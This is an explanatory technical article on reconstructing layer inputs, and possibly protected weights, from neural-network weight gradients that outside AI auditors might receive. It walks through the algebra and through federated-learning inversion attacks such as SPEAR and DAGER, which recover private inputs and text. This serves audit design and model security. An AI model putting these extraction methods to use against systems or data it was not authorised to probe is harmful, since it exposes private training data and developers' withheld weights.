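# What per-example weight gradients reveal: layer inputs, backpropagated errors and the risk of weight recovery

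## What is a weight gradient, and when would an auditor see one?

A weight gradient is a matrix of derivatives, one for each weight in a weight matrix of a neural network. Each derivative is the rate at which the network's error on an example changes as that weight changes. Developers compute these gradients constantly, because training consists mostly of adjusting every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Outsiders rarely see them, but some proposals for external audits of AI systems would give auditors access to gradients, among other things, while the developer keeps the weights private.

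### Layers, losses and backpropagation

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations on vectors, which are lists of numbers. The commonest link in the chain is the linear layer. It takes a vector x, multiplies it by a matrix W and adds a vector b, called the bias:

y = Wx + b

If x has n entries and y has m, then W has m rows and n columns, and the weight in row i and column j determines how strongly the j-th input contributes to the i-th output. Training sets W and b, which then stay the same across queries, while x and y change with every query. Researchers call such intermediate vectors activations, and the activation that a weight matrix multiplies is its layer input.

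Two linear layers in a row would be equivalent to a single linear layer, so designers put an activation function between them. A common choice, the ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. (Activation functions are different from the vectors called activations.) Running the whole chain from input to output is called the forward pass.

The loss is a single number that scores the model's output, with lower values for better answers. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model outputs a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024), a study of language-model gradients, defines the usual loss as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next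 token. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 2.3 if it was 0.1.

Backpropagation computes every derivative in a weight gradient in one sweep, applying the chain rule of calculus (multiply the derivatives of successive steps) from the output backwards. Estimating the gradient by changing each weight in turn and running the network again would take a forward pass per weight, and large models have billions of weights.

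The sweep starts at the logits, where the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability of that token, minus one if the token is correct. Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, the model gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the second is correct. The derivatives are then 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1, so raising the second logit would lower the loss and raising either of the others would increase it. The vector of these derivatives is the error vector of the last layer, written δ.

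Backpropagation through a linear layer multiplies δ by the transpose of W (W with its rows and columns swapped), which gives the derivative of the loss with respect to the layer's input. Backpropagation through an activation function then multiplies each entry of that derivative by the function's slope at the corresponding input from the forward pass. The result is the previous layer's error vector, and the process repeats back to the start of the network. Katz and colleagues describe δ as the backward pass's counterpart to the hidden states of the forward pass.

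At each linear layer, the sweep also yields the weight gradient, a matrix of the same shape as W. For one example and one position in the text, this gradient depends on the rest of the network only through two vectors, the layer input x and the error vector δ. In training, the developer subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from W, but it is also possible to compute and read the gradient without changing the model.

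### The weight matrices of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer looks up each token in an embedding table to get a vector of d numbers, then passes that vector through a stack of blocks. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. A block consists of attention, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The table lists the weight matrices in the order the model applies them. "Normalised" means that the model first rescales the vector to a standard size, as most transformers do.

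| Matrix | What it multiplies | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The residual stream at one position, normalised | A query vector, for comparison with the keys of other positions |
| Key | The same vector | A key vector; the match between a query and a key sets how much one position draws on another |
| Value | The same vector | A value vector, the content that other positions can draw on |
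| Output | The weighted mixture of value vectors that attention has assembled | A vector of d numbers that the block adds to the residual stream |
| MLP up | The residual stream after attention's contribution, normalised | A longer vector, often of 4d numbers |
| MLP down | The longer vector, after the activation function | A vector of d numbers that the block adds to the residual stream |
| Unembedding | The residual stream after the last block, normalised | One logit for each token in the vocabulary |

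Many recent models have a third MLP matrix, the gate, which multiplies the same vector as the up matrix, and many leave out the biases. If d is 4,096 and the MLP is four times as wide, each block's up matrix has about 67 million weights, and its gradient has as many entries. A language model applies the same matrix at every position, so a passage of 100 tokens has 100 different layer inputs, and the gradient for the passage is the sum of their contributions.

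### The auditor's position

Suppose an outside auditor wants to study a model, but the developer will not share its weights. The auditor writes an input text, chooses a loss and sends both to the developer's server. The server runs the forward and backward passes and returns the weight gradients for the matrices the auditor requested, but not the weights themselves.

The auditor can choose the loss, which need not be the one used in training. It could be the log probability of one harmful reply, or the difference between the logits for "yes" and "no". Each choice starts the backward pass from a different vector and so produces different error vectors, but the forward pass on the same text doesn't change.

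In federated learning, many devices train a shared model and send in gradients instead of their data. The observer of those gradients knows the weights and wants to learn the data. Most of the published algebra on what gradients reveal comes from this setting, so it needs some care when applied to an auditor who chose the data and wants to learn about the model.

An auditor can also cause a developer to compute gradients without seeing them. When a company lets customers fine-tune a model (train it further on their own examples) through an application programming interface (API), its servers compute weight gradients, use them to update the weights, and then discard them. The customer can only query the altered model.

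In the literature, auditors would use gradients mainly for attacks and diagnosis. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes algorithms that use gradients to search for inputs that make a model fail, and reports that they are much more effective against image models than unguided search. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) adds the search for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and attribution, which ranks the features of an input by their influence on the answer.

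Gradient-based attacks and attribution mostly need the input gradient, the derivative with respect to the model's input. The audit literature rarely distinguishes this from the weight gradient. Tlaie and Farrell, for example, refer to sensitivity to "inputs or parameters". The distinction matters in practice because a developer could support most gradient-based attacks by returning only input gradients.

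### Where gradients sit among the levels of access

The most influential classification of auditors' access to AI models is by Casper and colleagues. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model samples its next token, or some inner activations. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. Outside-the-box access covers material about the model, such as training data, source code and internal test results.

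Casper and colleagues place a further level, de facto white-box access, between grey-box and white-box access, and it fits the auditor described above. The auditor may run any white-box procedure on the model indirectly, through an API, but cannot copy the parameters. In their table of techniques, de facto white-box access allows gradient-based attacks, which grey-box access does not, and full white-box access adds only the ability to copy the parameters. Whether the API keeps the parameters from the auditor depends on what it returns, and Casper and colleagues warn that some internal quantities might let an auditor reconstruct parameters.

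The scheme is less clear about activations. Its definition of grey-box access includes them, yet the table marks interpretability work that relies on weights and activations as impossible at that level. According to the text, grey-box access covers a range, and the table presumably refers to a form closer to black-box access.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues give a more detailed list in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026). Grey-box access includes logits, inner neuron activations and fine-tuning on the auditor's own data. White-box access includes full access to activations, gradients and logits, and fine-tuning on a loss that the auditor designs. They describe gradients as "training signals", which suggests that they mean weight gradients. An auditor would therefore get at least some activations one access level before any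 gradients.

The same paper groups the items into three access levels, meant to match the standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The middle level, AL2, is meant to represent grey-box access, but its list consists of fine-tuning, control over sampling, log-probabilities and the responses of safety classifiers. Activations appear only at AL3, in the same line as gradients, so a developer could fully meet AL2 without showing an auditor any activations.

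Others draw the lines elsewhere:

- Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, make the levels explicitly cumulative, so that white-box access includes grey-box access. They define white-box access as full activations, weights and architecture, and do not name gradients. For an auditor who holds the weights the omission is harmless, since anyone with the weights and the architecture can compute the gradients. It leaves a gap for an interface that returns gradients and withholds weights.
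- Tlaie and Farrell keep the four levels from black-box to white-box, but rate gradient analysis as feasible with "grey to light-grey-box" access.
- *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), on investigations after an incident, uses "grey-box" for server logs, prompts and records of an agent's actions, with no model internals whatever.

A statement that an auditor had "grey-box access" therefore means little until someone lists the items.

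Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that external evaluators had not yet piloted white-box access on closed models, and Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely, if ever, received model internals. Evaluators have since gained more access, though it is hard to classify as black-box or white-box. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026 that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to Anthropic's internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessors, but not to model architecture. Sharing raw weight gradients would be hard to reconcile with that exclusion, because each gradient has the same shape as its weight matrix and so reveals the matrix's dimensions.

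In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire as outside assessors. OpenAI's examples of what assessors receive, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, include model checkpoints, source code and training data. They do not include gradients, though the list may be incomplete. It is also unclear what assessors can do with a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model. Charnock and colleagues count it as black-box access if the auditor may only sample text from it. Goodfire said it would have "deep access" to OpenAI's internal models and systems, but Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised that phrase as vague. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the assessments but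 thought they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Judging by these public accounts, an auditor who receives weight gradients through an interface is still hypothetical.

Researchers have also begun to measure how much access to activations helps auditors. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, gave simulated auditors first a model's output, then its logits or log-probabilities, then its hidden layers one at a time. They did not include gradients. In one task, auditors had to tell lies from honest replies in four open-weight language models, with a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On average, auditors with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by auditors with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. Further layers added little. Even with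 full access and all the data, the average fell from 0.99 on the type of lie the detectors had trained on to 0.67 on other types.

So activations can be very useful to an auditor, at least in familiar settings, and the usual ordering of access levels puts gradients above them. But nobody who drew up these levels shows that an auditor with weight gradients and no direct view of the activations could work the activations out. If gradients do reveal the vectors that pass through a model, can an auditor who collects enough of them also compute the weights that the interface was supposed to protect?

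## How does one example's gradient reveal the layer's input and error?

For one example at one position, the gradient of a linear layer's weight matrix is the outer product of the error vector δ and the layer input x, so each entry is one entry of δ times one entry of x. An auditor who receives this gradient can usually separate the two vectors with a few divisions, without knowing the weights.

### Why the gradient is an outer product

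For its i-th output, a linear layer computes

y_i = W_i1 x_1 + W_i2 x_2 + … + W_in x_n + b_i

Suppose the weight W_ij rises by a small amount ε. Then y_i rises by ε times x_j, and no other output changes, because W_ij appears in no other sum. By definition δ_i is the rate at which the loss changes with y_i, so the loss changes by δ_i times x_j times ε. Dividing by ε gives the derivative:

∂L/∂W_ij = δ_i x_j

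The bias is simpler. Raising b_i by ε raises y_i by exactly ε, so

∂L/∂b_i = δ_i

and the bias gradient is the error vector itself. In matrix form, the weight gradient G is

G = ∂L/∂W = δxᵀ

G is the outer product of δ and x. Row i of G is x multiplied by δ_i, and column j is δ multiplied by x_j. Every row is a multiple of x, so G has rank one (one linearly independent row). The gradient of an MLP up matrix with 67 million weights is therefore determined by only 4,096 + 16,384 = 20,480 numbers, the entries of x and δ.

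The derivation assumes that the forward pass uses W once. A sum of such products over many token positions is harder to take apart.

For example, a layer with three inputs and two outputs might have input x = (1, 2, −1) and backpropagated error δ = (0.5, −1). The server returns the second and third columns of this table, and the auditor computes the last.

| Output | Row of the weight gradient | Bias gradient | Row divided by bias gradient |
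|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0.5 | (1, 2, −1) |
| 2 | (−1, −2, 1) | −1 | (1, 2, −1) |

### Dividing by the bias gradient

The same division works for any output i whose bias gradient is not zero:

x_j = (∂L/∂W_ij) / (∂L/∂b_i)

One usable row of the gradient is enough to recover the input, however many outputs the layer has. *Minimal Model Structure Analysis for Input Reconstruction in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that an observer can reconstruct a single input from a fully connected network (one built from linear layers) with just one hidden node, whatever the network's depth.

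The formula comes from research on federated learning. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, credit Phong and colleagues (2017) with the first proof, for a single neuron and for a linear layer. *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* also traces the formula to Phong's team, but dates it to 2018. Fan, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Privacy Preserving Deep Learning*, derived it entry by entry for each layer of a fully connected network. Eltaras, Malluhi and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Privacy Vulnerabilities through Analytical Gradient Inversion Attacks*, used it as the first step of an attack on image classifiers.

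Geiping and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 shows that gradients can also uniquely determine the input to a whole network. It assumes that the network has a linear layer with a bias, preceded only by other linear layers, which may lack biases. It also assumes that the derivative of the loss with respect to each layer's output has at least one non-zero entry. In the proof, the bias gradient gives the error at one layer, and division gives that layer's input. The observer then uses the weights to carry the error back to the previous layer, divides again, and repeats this back to the start of the network.

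The auditor doesn't have those weights, so it can do the division but not the carrying back. An auditor who wants a particular layer's input can still get it by requesting that layer's gradients. The division requires no weights or knowledge of the other layers, and it gives the same answer for every loss that leaves a nonzero error at the layer.

*Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching* (Chen and Campbell, 2022) states the formula as a lemma that requires both the bias b_k and its gradient ∂L/∂b_k to be non-zero for some output k. The first condition is stricter than necessary. The derivative of y_k with respect to b_k is 1 whatever the value of b_k, so a bias of zero still has a usable gradient. The first condition can be replaced by requiring that the layer has a bias and that the server returns its gradient.

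Chen and Campbell's lemma also covers layers with no bias. It replaces the bias gradient with the derivative of the loss with respect to the next layer's input, multiplied by the slope of the activation function in between. This product equals δ_k. Chen and Campbell compute the derivative from the weights of the later layers, so an auditor who lacks those weights can't use this half of the lemma.

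Dividing a single row can go badly wrong if its δ_i is small. Suppose the layer in the example had a third output with δ_3 = 0.001. Its row should be (0.001, 0.002, −0.001). If the first entry arrives as 0.0015, division gives 1.5 for x_1, when the correct value is 1. It is safer to use all the rows at once:

x = Gᵀδ / ‖δ‖²

‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of δ. The formula is correct because Gᵀδ = xδᵀδ = x‖δ‖². For the original two outputs, Gᵀδ is (1.25, 2.5, −1.25) and ‖δ‖² is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, and dividing again gives (1, 2, −1).

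The result is a weighted average of the separate rows' answers, with row i weighted by δ_i²/‖δ‖². The faulty third row would have a weight below one millionth and shift x_1 by about 0.0000004. More generally, if every entry of G is off by an independent amount of typical size s, and δ is accurate, each entry of x is off by about s/‖δ‖, compared with s/|δ_i| when using row i alone. For a layer with 4,096 outputs and entries of δ of similar size, using all the rows makes the answer 64 times more accurate.

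### Layers without a bias

If a layer has no bias, the server can return only G, but the auditor can still factor it using the singular value decomposition. This decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of outer products of unit-length vectors, each multiplied by a positive number called a singular value. A rank-one matrix needs only one outer product. For G, the two unit vectors are x/‖x‖ and δ/‖δ‖, up to a shared change of sign, and the singular value is ‖x‖ times ‖δ‖. In the example, the unit vectors are about (0.41, 0.82, −0.41) and (0.45, −0.89), and the singular value is about 2.74. A second singular value well above zero would indicate that the gradient is a sum of several outer products.

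G does not determine how much of the 2.74 comes from x and how much from δ. The vectors (2, 4, −2) and (0.25, −0.5) have the same outer product as the original pair, and so do (−1, −2, 1) and (−0.5, 1). In general, cx and δ/c give the same G as x and δ for any non-zero number c. The auditor learns that the second entry of x is twice the first and that the third has the opposite sign, but not the size of x or its overall sign. A detector that takes the dot product of x with a fixed direction would give a score of unknown size, possibly with the wrong sign.

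Other parts of the transformer can narrow down c. A block's query, key and value matrices share a layer input, so they also share one value of c. Some models keep biases only on these three matrices, and a non-zero bias gradient from any of them fixes c. In an ungated ReLU MLP, the down matrix's input has no negative entries, which fixes the sign of c but not its size.

Normalisation looks more promising, since its purpose is to give vectors a standard size. A common type, RMSNorm, divides the residual stream r by its root mean square and then multiplies each entry by a trained number called a gain:

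x_j = g_j r_j / rms(r)

Before the gains scale it, the vector has length √d for any text, or 64 when d is 4,096. An auditor who knew the gains could divide the recovered direction by them, entry by entry, and rescale the result to length √d. Only the sign would remain unknown. But the gains are model parameters, and a developer who withholds the weights would presumably withhold them too. Knowing only a range for the gains still bounds the length of x. If every gain lies between 0.5 and 2, that length is between 32 and 128 when d is 4,096. Some implementations merge the gains into the next weight matrix before running the model, which leaves the outputs unchanged. The auditor then doesn't need the gains to find the input's length, because the input to the merged matrix has length exactly √d.

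### Recovering the last hidden state

The unembedding matrix, whose input is called the last hidden state, is the easiest place to determine c, because the auditor can often work out δ there without any bias gradient. With the usual cross-entropy loss at one position, δ is the predicted probabilities minus a one-hot vector that is 1 for the target token and 0 elsewhere. The auditor chose the target and can read the probabilities from the output.

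In the earlier example with three tokens, δ was (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). If the last hidden state were (2, −1), the rows of the gradient would be (1.4, −0.7), (−1.6, 0.8) and (0.2, −0.1). Dividing the second row by −0.8 recovers the hidden state (2, −1), with the right size and sign.

For the target token's row, the auditor needs only that token's probability, which they can compute from the loss. A loss of 1.61 corresponds to a probability of 0.2, and so to an error of −0.8. Even without any output, the auditor would still know the error's sign, because the target token's entry in δ is never positive.

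A different loss removes even the division. Suppose the auditor asks for the gradient of the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", where each word is one token. The error vector is then 1 for "yes", −1 for "no" and 0 for every other token. The "yes" row of the gradient is the last hidden state itself. (This assumes that the unembedding matrix produces the logits directly, with no further function applied to them.)

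This works for long texts too. If the loss depends on the logits at one position only, the error at the unembedding matrix is zero at every other position, so the gradient is still a single outer product. The same isn't true of matrices earlier in the model, because attention spreads the error over earlier positions. Some models use the same matrix for the embedding table and the unembedding, which adds a second contribution to the gradient. This affects only the rows of tokens that occur in the input text, so the auditor can use the row of a token that doesn't occur there.

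Experiments on image classifiers support the algebra, though under different conditions. Wang, Velipasalar and Gursoy (2023), in *Maximum Knowledge Orthogonality Reconstruction with Gradients in Federated Learning*, recover the input of a one-layer classifier exactly by dividing the correct label's row of the weight gradient by its bias gradient. Wang, Liang and He (2024), in *Towards Eliminating Hard Label Constraints in Gradient Inversion Attacks*, study the harder case of a layer with no bias. Their observer knows the weights but not the label, which may be "soft", meaning that it divides the probability among several classes. Each row of the last layer's gradient is x multiplied by p_r − y_r, the predicted probability of class r minus its share of the label, so the observer needs to find only one such number to recover x.

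The observer tries many values of that number. Each value gives a candidate x, which the observer runs through the known last layer to obtain a candidate label. The search stops when this label has the expected form, such as one high entry with all the others equal. In tests on a thousand images from each of three datasets, Wang, Liang and He recovered labels of this form in at least 99% of cases.

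They also show that the search can't succeed without such prior knowledge. The entries of the implied label add up to one for every candidate value, so checking their sum can't rule any candidate out. In one example, every value across a 1.5-fold range gave a valid label, which leaves the size of x uncertain by the same factor. Knowing the weights therefore isn't enough to determine c. The auditor instead knows the target but not the weights, which is the better position for this matrix.

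Wang, Liang and He found the last layer's input, then carried the error back through a four-layer network without biases and reconstructed the original images. On a hundred images with labels of the kind described above, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image accuracy, averaged 51 decibels. On one sample image, the direct calculation reached 51 decibels, while two methods that search for an input with matching gradients reached 8 and 10. The missing biases did not protect the images from an observer who had the weights. They give partial protection against an auditor who lacks the weights and so can't carry the error back from the last layer.

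### Zero errors

Recovery fails completely if δ is zero, because G is then a matrix of zeros whatever x is. As Geiping and colleagues point out, nobody can distinguish two inputs by their gradients if both gradients are zero.

The gradient still reveals x when a few entries of δ are zero. ReLU has a slope of 0 for any unit whose output is 0, called an inactive unit (Eltaras and colleagues). Backpropagation multiplies by the slope, so in an MLP with ReLU every inactive unit has a zero row in the gradient of the up matrix. The active units have non-zero rows as long as the loss depends on them, and each of those rows is a multiple of x. The auditor loses x at that matrix only if all the units are inactive. Smoother activation functions, which most recent language models use, rarely have a slope of exactly zero.

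If the input is a single token, attention has only one position to attend to and gives it a weight of 1, whatever the query and key vectors are. Changing the query or key matrix then has no effect on the loss, so both gradients are zero. The value matrix multiplies the same vector x, but its gradient is usually not zero, so the auditor can find the direction of x from that gradient.

Zeros also arise when the model gives the correct token a probability of 1, because the probabilities then equal the one-hot vector and δ is zero throughout the network. In this case, Wang, Liang and He used the model's own prediction as the label, which solves their problem but does not recover x. Models are more often nearly certain than completely certain. Geiping and colleagues found that gradients were much smaller in trained networks than in untrained ones, but rarely exactly zero.

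They also describe how a dishonest server in federated learning could enlarge the gradients again by swapping two rows of the classifier's last weight matrix, so that the network is confidently wrong. An auditor can get the same effect without deceiving anyone by naming an unlikely token as the target. If the model assigns a probability of 1 to one token and the auditor names another, δ at the unembedding matrix has one entry of 1 and one of −1, which is about as large as δ can be.

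### Small numbers and rounding

Fan and colleagues conclude that, even when δ is not zero, people would not typically recover inputs directly in practice, because they consider the calculation "always numerically unstable". They treat recovery as a system of linear equations with the bias gradients as coefficients, and warn that a tiny change to a coefficient near zero can make the solution arbitrarily large.

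Their own theorem supports a milder conclusion. Let B be the diagonal matrix of bias gradients, and let E_B and E_W be the inaccuracies in the bias and weight gradients. If ‖B⁻¹E_B‖ is less than 1, the relative error in the recovered x is at most

κ(B) / (1 − ‖B⁻¹E_B‖) × (‖E_B‖/‖B‖ + ‖E_W‖/‖W‖)

where W stands here for the weight gradient. The condition number κ(B) measures how far the system can magnify inaccuracies. For a diagonal matrix it is the largest entry divided by the smallest, ignoring signs. It is 2 for the original example, and 1,000 if the auditor includes the third output with δ_3 = 0.001.

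But under the theorem, the observer can choose which rows to use. If the observer uses only the row with the largest bias gradient, the condition number is 1. If that row and its bias gradient are each off by 1%, the bound is 0.02/0.99, or about 2%. The instability therefore comes from particular rows, which an auditor can leave out or give little weight, as the formula with ‖δ‖² does automatically. The accurate images that Wang, Liang and He reconstructed by division are also evidence against Fan and colleagues' conclusion.

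Enough noise can still make the calculation fail. Wang, Liang and He added random noise to the last layer's gradients for 100 images. They recovered every label when the noise variance was 0.01 or less. At a variance of 0.1, they recovered 45% with one type of noise and 36% with another. The network was untrained, so its gradients were probably larger than a trained model's, and less noise would presumably be enough to prevent recovery from a trained model.

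Rounding is a smaller problem than added noise because its size is proportional to the number being rounded. Servers often run large models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps eight significant binary digits, so rounding changes a number by at most about 0.4%. The quotient of two rounded numbers can be off by about 0.8%, whether the row's δ_i is tiny or large. Inaccuracies from earlier in the backward pass cancel in the quotient if the server uses the same computed δ for the weight and bias gradients.

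The other common 16-bit format, float16, keeps more digits but covers a narrower range. It rounds values with magnitude below about 0.00000003 to zero, so small gradients can be lost. Developers who train models in float16 avoid this by multiplying the loss by a large constant, and an auditor who chooses the loss can do the same. Multiplying the loss by 1,000 makes δ and G a thousand times larger and leaves x unchanged.

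## What is lost when the gradient sums over many tokens or examples?

The gradient for a whole text is a sum of outer products, one for each token. The sum usually determines the spaces spanned by the layer inputs and by the error vectors, but not the individual vectors. To recover one token's activations, an auditor needs either extra knowledge about the vectors or a query that separates the tokens' contributions.

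### The rank of the sum

Let x_t and δ_t be the layer input and the error vector at position t. For a text of T tokens, the gradient is

G = δ_1x_1ᵀ + δ_2x_2ᵀ + … + δ_Tx_Tᵀ = ΔXᵀ

where the columns of X are the T inputs and the columns of Δ are the T errors. The same formula covers a batch of examples, with one term for each token of each example. If the server averages the loss instead of adding it up, every error shrinks by the same factor and the inputs don't change.

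Each row of G is a linear combination of the T inputs, so G has rank at most T. *SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024), a study of federated learning, states this bound for batches. For a text of 100 tokens, the gradient of an MLP up matrix with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs has rank at most 100, while a matrix of that shape can have rank up to 4,096.

The rank can also be lower than T. A position with zero error adds nothing to the sum, and two positions with the same input x together add only one term, (δ_1 + δ_2)xᵀ. Positions share an input in the first block of models that leave position information out of the embeddings. The attention input there depends only on the token, so it is the same for every "the" in the text. Katz and colleagues measured the ranks of gradients in real language models.

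Bouros and Liavas (2026), in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints*, point out that an observer who doesn't know the batch size can typically infer it from the rank when there is no noise. The auditor wrote the text and so already knows T, but can use the rank to check how many positions contributed.

If the inputs are linearly independent and the errors are too, the rows of G span the same space as the inputs, and the columns span the same space as the errors. The singular value decomposition gives a basis for each. If a direction is perpendicular to every row of G, the auditor can rule out any input with a component along it. But if the text has as many linearly independent inputs as the layer's input has entries, the inputs span the whole space and the auditor can't rule anything out.

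### Why the individual vectors are not determined

Take any invertible T × T matrix A, and replace Δ by ΔA and X by X(A⁻¹)ᵀ. The gradient is the same as before:

(ΔA)(X(A⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = ΔAA⁻¹Xᵀ = ΔXᵀ = G

Suppose, for example, that a text has two tokens and the gradient is the 2 × 2 identity matrix. The first token's input and error could both be (1, 0), and the second token's could both be (0, 1). But the first token's could instead both be (1, 1)/√2 and the second's both (1, −1)/√2, because the outer products for these two tokens also add up to the identity matrix.

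Dimitrov and colleagues prove that if G is the sum of r independent pairs, exactly one invertible r × r matrix connects any factorisation of G to the true inputs and errors. The only ambiguity is therefore in that matrix's r² entries. With one token, there is one free number, the unknown scale c of a layer without a bias.

A bias gradient removes part of the ambiguity. It is the sum of the errors, so the alternative errors ΔA must have the same sum as the original ones, which requires each row of A to add up to 1. These r constraints leave r² − r free numbers, which is 0 for one token, 2 for two tokens and 9,900 for a hundred. The input and error are therefore fully determined only when there is one token.

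In the example, the first pair of tokens has a bias gradient of (1, 1) and the second has (√2, 0), so the bias gradient distinguishes them. But the weight and bias gradients together still don't determine the inputs and errors. The errors (2, 0) and (−1, 1), with the inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), give the same gradients as the first pair: the identity matrix for the weights and (1, 1) for the bias.

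It is easier to see what the bias gradient adds by dividing each row by its entry, as for a single token. For output i, the result is

(δ_1i x_1 + … + δ_Ti x_T) / (δ_1i + … + δ_Ti)

where δ_ti is the error of token t at output i. This is a weighted average of the inputs, with weights that add up to 1. Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, start from this formula. Some weights can be negative, so the "average" can lie well outside the range of the inputs. Bouros and Liavas draw the geometric consequence: with two tokens, all the ratios lie on the straight line through the two inputs, and with three, on the plane through all three. In the example, the ratios are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both inputs must lie on the line where the two entries add up to 1. The inputs (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) lie on it, and (1, 1)/√2 doesn't.

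When the gradient sums over several tokens, dividing a row of the weight gradient by its bias gradient gives a mixture of the tokens' inputs, which looks like an activation but belongs to no token. Comparing several rows reveals this, because different rows give different mixtures. An auditor can still read off a detector's score if it is constant across the text, because a direction that has the same dot product with all the mixtures normally has that dot product with every token's input. If the score varies from token to token, the auditor gets only mixtures of its values.

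Asking for the gradients of many losses on the same text doesn't help the auditor unless they know something about the errors. Each loss has its own errors Δ_k, but the inputs X are the same, so G_k = Δ_kXᵀ. With or without bias gradients, a single matrix A can therefore transform the inputs and every loss's errors without changing any of the gradients.

### Using the zeros that ReLU leaves

Researchers in federated learning have found several kinds of extra information that can be used to separate the summed contributions. One is the pattern of zeros in the errors of a layer followed by a ReLU, where every inactive unit has zero error. In an untrained network, about half the units are inactive for any given input.

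With two tokens, this makes the inputs easy to separate. About a quarter of the rows of G belong to units that are active only for the first token, and these rows are all multiples of x_1. Another quarter are multiples of x_2, a quarter are mixtures of the two, and a quarter are zero. Without knowing the weights, the auditor can find the two large groups of parallel rows and divide a row from each by its bias gradient to recover both inputs exactly.

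With 20 tokens, only about one row in 52,000 belongs to a single token. Dimitrov and colleagues therefore look for rows where a given token is absent, which are half of all rows. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Factor G into LR with the singular value decomposition, where L has T columns. The true errors are then Δ = LQ for some unknown T × T matrix Q.
2. Pick T − 1 rows of L at random. If one token happens to be inactive in all of them, its column q of Q gives zero when multiplied by each of these rows. That normally determines q up to its scale.
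3. Compute Lq. For a correct q this is one token's error vector, and about half its entries are zero. For a wrong q it is a mixture of errors with far fewer zeros, so the algorithm discards it.
4. Once there are enough candidates, choose T of them and use the bias gradient to find their scales. The inputs are then the rows of Q⁻¹R.

Random picks rarely succeed in step 2. The expected number of picks grows exponentially with the batch size and is about 180,000 for a batch of 16.

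Dimitrov and colleagues tested the algorithm mainly on small fully connected image classifiers. With batches of 20 images and layers 200 units wide, it recovered 99% of batches exactly, apart from numerical error, in about two minutes each. At a batch size of 24, the rate fell to 63% because more batches reached the limit of two billion picks. When the researchers added noise about as large as a typical gradient entry, the recovered images still had a peak signal-to-noise ratio above 28 decibels.

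Two of their other tests recover the inputs of hidden layers, which is closer to an auditor's aims. In an untrained network with six layers, the algorithm recovered the inputs of the first four layers in at least 99% of batches and those of the fifth in 83%. The fifth layer took 70 minutes per batch. After 5,000 training steps, the fifth layer took less than a minute per batch and its success rate was above 95%. In VGG16, a pretrained image classifier, the recovered inputs of the first linear layer had an average similarity of 0.984 to the true ones, where 1 is perfect.

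The successor, *SPEAR++* (2025), replaces the random picks with a search. It starts from a random q of length 1 and adjusts it to reduce the sum of the absolute values of the entries of Lq, which tends to make many of those entries zero. The table gives its success rates with the better of two search methods, on 100 batches of CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs).

| Width of the layer | Batch size | Batches recovered |
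|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20 | 95% |
| 200 | 30 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 65 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 41% |
| 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| 4,000 | 210 | 77% |

The largest feasible batch grew with the width of the layer, though slightly more slowly than in proportion.

Both algorithms use the layer's weights and bias only for a check that helps them choose among the candidates. They first select the candidates with the most zeros, which requires only the gradients. They then run the reconstructed inputs through the layer and check that its negative outputs match the zero errors, which an auditor can't do without the weights. According to Dimitrov and colleagues, the first step alone typically finds most of the correct directions, but the check becomes more important as batches grow. An auditor could therefore probably separate a short text, but would make more errors on a longer one.

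The larger obstacle is that most recent language models use smooth activation functions, which leave almost no exact zeros. Bouros and Liavas note that the guarantees of exact recovery don't directly extend to such functions. Blind source separation, which relies on statistical assumptions about the mixed signals, may be a better starting point for these models. Bouros and Liavas describe an earlier attack that applies this method to gradients, but it recovered inputs only approximately, with a similarity of 0.939 in the VGG16 test.

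### Testing candidate tokens

An observer can also exploit the fact that text is made from a finite set of tokens. *DAGER* (Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2024) uses this to recover private text from a language model's gradients. For each token in the vocabulary and each position, it computes the vector that would enter the first attention layer and measures that vector's distance from the space spanned by the gradient of the query matrix. The distance should be close to zero if the text has that token at that position, and otherwise it almost certainly won't be, as long as the text has fewer tokens than the vector has entries.

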